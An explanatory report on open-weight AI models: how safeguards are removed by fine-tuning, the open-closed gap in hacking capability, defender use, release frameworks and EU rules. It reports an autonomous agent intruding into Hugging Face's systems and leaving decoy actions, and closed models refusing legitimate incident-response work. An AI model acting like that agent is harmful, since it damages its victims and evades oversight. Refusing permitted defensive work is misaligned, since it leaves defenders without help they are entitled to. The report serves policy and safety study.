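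Removing GRAM's cybersecurity module may not remove the model's ability to find flaws in software. Roland and colleagues trained the module on research papers and showed that the model was worse at predicting such papers without it. But the main weights had still learned from a large collection of ordinary code, and the researchers did not test whether a model that programs very well can find flaws without having read a paper on hacking.

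Virology has some of the same difficulty, since vaccine researchers need facts that could also help someone make a weapon. The overlap is easier to manage there because far fewer people work on dangerous viruses than on software, and a developer could give those researchers a separate version of the model.

### Making tampering more expensive

No known method makes the safeguards in an open-weight model permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so developers can only hope to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". Even if a subject is perfectly filtered out of a model's training data, the model can still learn it through further training.

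O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to cost an attacker more than computing power. They admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, because someone with the equipment and skill for 100 can continue at little extra cost. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. To put real weapons knowledge back into a filtered model, an attacker would need experts to find and check the material, and anyone with access to such experts has less need of the model. Removing refusals requires no such expertise, because the model already has the knowledge.

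Making safeguards harder to remove therefore deters some people more than others. Filtering could put dangerous biology out of reach of a novice working alone, but a government laboratory already has the data and the staff. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of tampering comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

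But only one group has to pay for the tampering, because, as Tse and colleagues also note, whoever makes a harmful variant can pass it on to any number of others. If tampering costs $100,000 and the result appears on a public website, the next user pays nothing. High costs therefore protect better against groups that have reasons to keep their work secret, such as a state weapons programme, than against someone who wants to give the result away.

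The cost of removing a safeguard can also fall after a model is released. The weights stay the same while computers get cheaper and newer models get better at preparing training data, so a safeguard that would be expensive to remove today may not be in five years. A delay is still useful if other protections, such as screening of DNA orders, improve in the meantime.

Developers could make their durability claims easier to judge by reporting how a model's harmfulness and general ability change as tampering increases, as Zloczower and colleagues did. A test at one level of tampering shows only whether the safeguard withstands that level. Results across many levels would let outsiders compare the effort needed to break the safeguard with the resources of the people they are worried about.

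## Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

An attacker who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model gets a capable assistant, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Defenders can also have a head start, because the most capable models are closed and their developers choose who uses them first. How much this helps depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the closed ones and how much defenders can fix before then.

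### How long is the head start?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest called for more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

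The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model. AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

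These results don't show that a model could break into a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Refusals hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro declined a few tasks, and AISI asked again.

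The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Price matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The chance would be lower on a real network, because failed attempts can alert the defenders and a model may keep failing at the same step.

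AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. K3 completed the 32-step attack in one in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American closed models. One of those closed models completed the attack in six of its ten attempts, and another in seven.

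K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best closed models managed to run code of their choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, while K3 never did. But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would have had to get past those filters, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

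### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch's estimate is shorter, with Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, putting the average gap at four months over the first months of 2026.

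The shortest recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used an index that combines general tests to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a much bigger gap on tests whose questions are secret than on tests whose questions are public.

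| Source | What it measured | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
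| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between open and closed models depends partly on the subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers would learn least where that model refuses to answer, and closed models refuse many hacking requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and a developer can make up for the missing answers with its own training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model then scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

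Public test questions probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train models to do well on them, deliberately or not. The gap also depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. This accounts for the whole difference between Raschka's two figures.

Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For defenders, the time that matters starts when they get access to the closed model. That may be months after its developer first had it, and later still for organisations outside an early-access programme.

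### Did the capabilities of April 2026 arrive on schedule?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month. These two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten (Yellow, *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*).

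If the gap of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would reach this level between 7 August and 7 November. AISI had warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump.

Kimi K3, at the end of July, fell short of the Mythos threshold. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, is a borderline case, though Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, quotes his own earlier judgement that it had crossed the threshold "by all measures" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Counting back six to seven months from Lee and Barry's October estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, around the announcement of Mythos Preview.

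AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. Results on the new networks can't be compared directly with April's, but an open-weight model that matches a closed model from June has very probably passed the level reached in April. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed broadly the same.

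Tests of Kimi K3 in July showed that freely available models had not closed the gap, and defenders were making heavy use of the time that remained. Some commentators had thought the head start was already over, including Uren (2026), who wrote in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these models had caught up.

### What defenders did with the time

The best-documented example is Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in it, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity, and Anthropic says the fixes went out to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months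 of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for directing them.

The Firefox case is a strong argument for giving defenders early access to closed models. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws months before attackers could download a model of similar ability. Publishing the weights in April would have given both sides the model on the same day.

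However, a fix protects nobody until users install it, and the fix itself can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so a repair can appear there before the update reaches people's computers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, which used them to find the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. In one attack, the attacker only had to get a user to visit a website to be able to copy files from the user's computer. As Mozilla repairs more flaws with AI, it publishes more repairs that attackers can study, so it also has to deliver updates faster.

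Criminals have shown interest in open-weight models too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. The article also quotes the security company Graphistry, which called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

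It is unclear whether this interest has led to more damage. In mid-September the security specialist Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that attackers don't need new flaws while years-old ones still work. In October a flood of newly disclosed critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, led people to coin the name "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After Black October he largely stood by this, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

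Neither observation decides the question. A quiet September may only mean that attackers are slow to change their methods, and successful defenders would also produce a wave of disclosures. A better measure would be how many organisations are breached through flaws that AI found, and how many of those attacks used open-weight models, though attackers seldom leave evidence of that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

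In July 2026 Hugging Face urgently needed an open-weight model to respond to an intrusion. An autonomous AI agent was inside part of the company's systems from 9 to 13 July. The intrusion was flagged by the company's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine warnings. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which staff had to use to work out what the agent had done, which passwords and access keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

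Hugging Face first gave the log to closed models, which Forlini (2026) identifies in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally kept the log, including the stolen credentials it mentioned, inside the company during this analysis.

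The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defence in an emergency and that an open-weight model can be used instead, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, with its own processors, many people who can run a large model, and a business built on sharing models. The attacker used closed OpenAI models, so open weights helped only the defender in this case, but another attacker could have used GLM-5.2 too.

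According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A company that had registered in advance for this kind of work would probably have met far fewer refusals, but it would still have had to send the attacker's data and its own compromised credentials to an outside provider. A contract might make that acceptable to many companies, but not to all. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

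GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being several months behind the closed frontier, even though the attacker's models included an OpenAI prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of defence therefore depends on having some capable open-weight model available, but it does not require developers to release the weights of every new frontier model immediately.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

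A week after the disclosure, while US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of companies published a letter organised by Microsoft in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Anthropic, 2026). Both sides have money at stake, since many signatories sell chips, hosting or software used with open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

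The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and open weights put such models in more hands. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. The signatories are right that attackers don't depend on open weights, since state hackers have misused Claude and ChatGPT. But their argument doesn't show that defenders need *open* models, because Mozilla got early access to a better model than attackers could download. Open weights matter more to the many defenders whom developers wouldn't think to offer early access, and to those who can't send their data elsewhere.

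The letter's signatories say that open weights let a broad community find weaknesses in models and develop safeguards. Amodei denies that openness necessarily makes this easier. Much of the research on tampering would have been impossible without open weights, which supports the letter, but it has mostly shown how easily safeguards can be removed. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where outsiders' discoveries lead to repairs that everyone can adopt, but weaknesses in models are easier to share than repairs.

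The letter's strongest claim is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test run by OpenAI, a closed developer, which disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had gone public. Amodei does not answer this point directly, though he agrees that open weights give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses.

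The two sides disagree about distillation less than they appear to. The signatories defend it as a common technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Amodei accepts targeted measures but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, enforcement would also give defenders more time. It would help less if developers such as Z.ai can give their models the same hacking skills by training them on practice tasks.

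Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about misuse, because the people misusing them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also says that his greatest fear, an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's, has nothing to do with whether anyone publishes the weights. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo compulsory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

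The main disagreement is over when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. That rule is reasonable for a hosted model but poor for open weights, which nobody can recall once the harm appears. Testing in advance, however, can miss a danger or exaggerate one. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China might agree at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest.

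### Software and biology

Amodei's main example of an imbalance between attack and defence is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years. A rough calculation shows why the time matters. Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first reveals a danger. Then

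time exposed = time defenders need − capability gap

A head start of a few months is valuable for defending software but far too short for protecting people from a new virus. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months. A software company that needs two months to find its flaws, repair them and deliver the updates would finish four months before attackers could download a comparable model. If protecting people from a new virus takes two years, they would be exposed for eighteen months, and doubling the gap to a year would still leave them exposed for twelve.

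The difference comes from how each kind of defence spreads. Mozilla writes a fix once and sends it to hundreds of millions of computers at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case. It was extremely fast, but the first American authorisation came only in December 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

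Open-weight models are not far behind in biology either. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The tests did not measure how well a person could use the model in a laboratory, and Amodei's imbalance will matter only if models become useful there. Defences such as DNA screening will have to be in place before that happens.

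Not all software is fixed quickly. Firefox updates itself, but many hospital devices and factory controllers run for years on software that nobody updates, and attackers still successfully exploit flaws that old. Six months' warning may help the owners of such machines little more than it would help against a biological virus.

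## How can a developer decide whether to release a model's weights?

Developers of open-weight models choose when to publish, so they partly determine how much warning defenders get. A careful developer estimates the most dangerous thing anyone could make from its model, then compares that estimate with a limit it set beforehand.

### Testing what a model could become

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting its refusals. This is useful for a hosted model, because customers get the same model the developer tested. It is of little use for downloadable weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

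OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how large the difference can be between a model as shipped and the same model after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* includes a set of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 per cent. The shipped model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored higher than the experts.

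The quantity a developer needs to know is

worst case = max D(a(w)), over every modification a in A

Here w is the list of weights, D measures how dangerous a model is, and A contains every modification that somebody can afford to make. A developer can try only a few of these, so the worst case is at least as high as the highest score it finds. Casper and colleagues note that research has focused on fine-tuning, although merging, quantisation and the removal of some weights can also make a model less safe. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so these need particular care.

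Few developers publish such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company has since included adversarial fine-tuning in its tests of Inkling.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve a finished model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They tested two of the three dangers OpenAI tracks, biology and hacking. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

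The researchers trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to solve biology problems using a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared these versions mainly with OpenAI's closed model o3, which represented what an attacker might already get by tricking a hosted service. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

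The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It clearly beat the rival open-weight models on only one test, which involved working out what had gone wrong in 52 laboratory procedures. Scientists had written these up from their own work, and they were not online. On SecureBio's tests, the modified model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

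The extra hacking practice hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses in AI agents, and Kimi K3's results a year later suggest that developers have since reduced them. The finding that hacking practice adds little may therefore not hold for newer models.

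The results supported release in two ways. First, the modified gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level for biology. A model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Second, the release seemed to add little to what other open-weight models could do. The researchers say both findings contributed to the decision, but they warn against relying on the second alone because small increases can add up.

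The margin was probably narrow in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it had launched the month before, as "High". The researchers also say a real attacker might do better than they did, because they used small training sets and simple software tools, and did not try to put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Another way to get more from a model is to let it try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

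### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI had faced a similar decision in 2019 and released its GPT-2 model in stages. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February, it published only the smallest of four versions. It said that people might use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. Many researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work.

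| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI gave the larger versions to research partners and looked for signs of misuse. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size made little difference. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist movements. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

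The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but it didn't keep the technology scarce for that long. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of donated computing. Any developer that withholds a model will have the same trouble keeping the technology scarce if others know how to build one.

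The lack of observed misuse is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or people may have misused it where OpenAI couldn't see.

### What staged release can reveal today

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, so it could learn something about the risks of each version from the one before. Developers now more often release a single model to a widening group of users. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai, citing the risk of misuse, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.ai first let selected security organisations test the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

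During the hosted stage, a developer can see which requests get past the model's refusals, what unexpected uses people find and which faults they report. It can still fix the model or cancel the release. If it also offers fine-tuning, it can see how customers try to change the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering fine-tuning for this reason would normally not restrict the training data, so that malicious customers would have little reason to disguise what they submit. The developer would then be running harmful variants on its own machines, so it would have to watch them closely.

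A developer learns much less from a hosted stage about people who want to hide what they are doing. If Z.ai has announced that the weights are coming, a criminal can wait a few weeks and use them in private. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a release will be safe. It also can't show what people will do with the model a year later, when they have better software for running it.

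Casper and colleagues describe intermediate stages that are more technical. A developer could give users most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without the developer. But users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth for every token is slow. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only with inputs it has prepared, but so far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, several thousand times fewer than gpt-oss has.

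### Where should the limit be?

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues that gives developers a procedure for setting limits. It takes its red and yellow lines from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. Yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safety measures.

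To decide how close to these lines an open-weight model may come, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How releasing the weights changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs and who supervises it | Anyone can run it anywhere, often with no supervision |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Everyone from casual users to states gets the model at once |
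| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a harm possible | The developer must count what a well-resourced team could add |
| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent or recover from harm | Defenders get the model too, if they can adapt fast enough |

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Releasing the weights increases that danger even if the model is no more capable. Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower maximum capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so a model could be safe enough to offer as a service but too capable to publish.

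They write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on a society's resilience, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer in a country that screens all DNA orders would have to consider countries that don't.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

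Loss of control gets less attention. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that openness increases it. Meta similarly argues in its framework that loss of control is about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company.

Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement of the four dimensions, not a pass mark on each. This lets a developer account for unusual circumstances, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

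### Meta's numbers and a proposal for tiers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is used to rate a model's risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. When Meta considers publishing a model's weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. It also tests whether the safeguards hold up against people who can train the model further themselves.

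Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with a set of simple puzzles. If, in every category, the model has less than a 75 per cent chance of solving them within ten attempts, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise it treats the risk as high until it has run harder tests. It confirms the high rating if the model can break into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, or write a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

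That last rule should be very hard to meet with open weights. In Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology, a model refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a range of typical attacks. Refusals can be enough for a hosted model but not for published weights, so a model that is high-risk without its safeguards should almost never qualify for open release unless the developer has removed the dangerous knowledge from it.

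Muse Glimmer avoids this problem in at least one area, since Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". For the much more capable Muse Spark Open, Meta's promised evaluation report would have to show either that the model was below the high level without safeguards or that its safeguards withstand further training. Meta's framework requires a "prompt" update to the report when a closed model becomes open, but doesn't require Meta to publish the update before releasing the weights.

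*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods, and that developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. Anyone could still download most models. For models above a threshold, identified researchers could apply for a copy, as they do for medical data from UK Biobank, or experiment on protected machines without receiving the weights. The leak of LLaMA is a good reason to prefer protected machines to vetted downloads for dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

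### Taking one model through the decision

In an invented example of how these rules could work together, a developer has trained a model with 500 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. Before testing, it sets maximum scores on a laboratory problem-solving test of 60 per cent for hosted models and 55 per cent for open-weight ones. For hacking, it uses Meta's rules.

| Test | As shipped | After further training | Best existing open-weight model |
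|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking puzzles, within ten attempts | 66% | 81% | 78% |
| Realistic networks entered without an alarm | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laboratory problems | 4%, mostly refusals | 58% | 49% |

A developer that tested only the shipped model would release its weights. The modified model scores above 75 per cent on the hacking puzzles, so the developer runs the harder tests. The model fails to enter any of the networks and finds no critical flaw it can exploit, so the hacking results do not rule out release. Its biology score of 58 per cent is acceptable for a hosted service but too high for open weights.

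The developer therefore delays releasing the weights. Meanwhile, it offers the model as a hosted service, gives a few biology laboratories supervised access, and trains a new version on data that excludes the dangerous biology. The developer can publish the new version if it scores 45 per cent even after further training, but keeps the weights private if it still scores 57 per cent. If the original had scored 75 per cent and crossed a red line, the developer would have suspended the hosted release as well.

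Suppose that during the delay a competitor publishes a model that scores 57 per cent. The original model would then score only one point higher than a model anyone can download. A developer who looked only at marginal risk would release it, even though it is still above the limit of 55. The developer has to decide before the tests whether the limit applies regardless of what others do, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever answer permits release.

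### Who checks the developer?

In every published case, the company that wanted to release the model also judged whether it was safe. At Meta, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approves each deployment. In August 2026, Axios reported Zuckerberg as saying that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them. This would be an effective check if the board can see the full test results and stop a release.

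Outside testers help, though the developer usually picks them. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI to test for risks from weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research to test for scheming and sabotage. The testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where they assessed safeguards, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. These findings concern marginal risk, so they don't show how dangerous Inkling is in absolute terms.

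Voluntary rules also don't guarantee that outsiders will see the results. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework, in which it had not promised one at the time. Meta does promise reports in the current version.

Z.ai's record is less clear. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work there, present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Their source for the safety evaluations is a Z.ai post on X, and they don't report the results or say which of their three zones the model was in. Government institutes and other outsiders have tested GLM models, but those tests can't show how Z.ai reached its decision. Z.ai could show that the procedure works by publishing its assessment of GLM-5.3 under the new framework.

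### What changes after release

A model's worst case can worsen after the developer measures it, as tampering gets cheaper and people write better software for running models as agents. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release, but such tests come too late for weights already published.

The developer can instead leave a margin for later improvements in tools. If its limit is 55 per cent and it expects better tools to add 8 points while the model is in use, it should publish only if the modified model scores 47 per cent or less. Nobody knows how to predict this gain well, but a developer that leaves no margin is predicting that it will be zero, which is implausible.

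Other developers can also undo the effect of a careful decision. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. Özcan and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek's updated R1, which was free to download and scored higher on general benchmarks, though they acknowledge that such benchmarks do not measure the same risk. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss that summer for more safety tests. Two of the rival models in OpenAI's study, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

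A developer that withholds its weights can delay a danger only until someone else publishes a comparable model. When several developers are about to reach the same level, one company's refusal may delay the danger by only weeks and lose the company users and influence, so competitors have little reason to follow its example.

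## What do governments require of open-weight models?

By December 2026, the European Union had binding rules that covered open-weight models. The United States had no federal law on releasing weights, though its officials had considered sanctions over Chinese models. China had drafted export controls with special terms for open-source releases.

### The European exemption for open-source models

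The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. Releasing a model for free can count as putting it on the market, and so can uploading it from China or America to a site like Hugging Face, though the site does not become the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

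A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, training LLaMA-7B took about 4 × 10²² operations, which is below the limit, and training LLaMA-65B took about 5.5 × 10²³, which is above it.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models.

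| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
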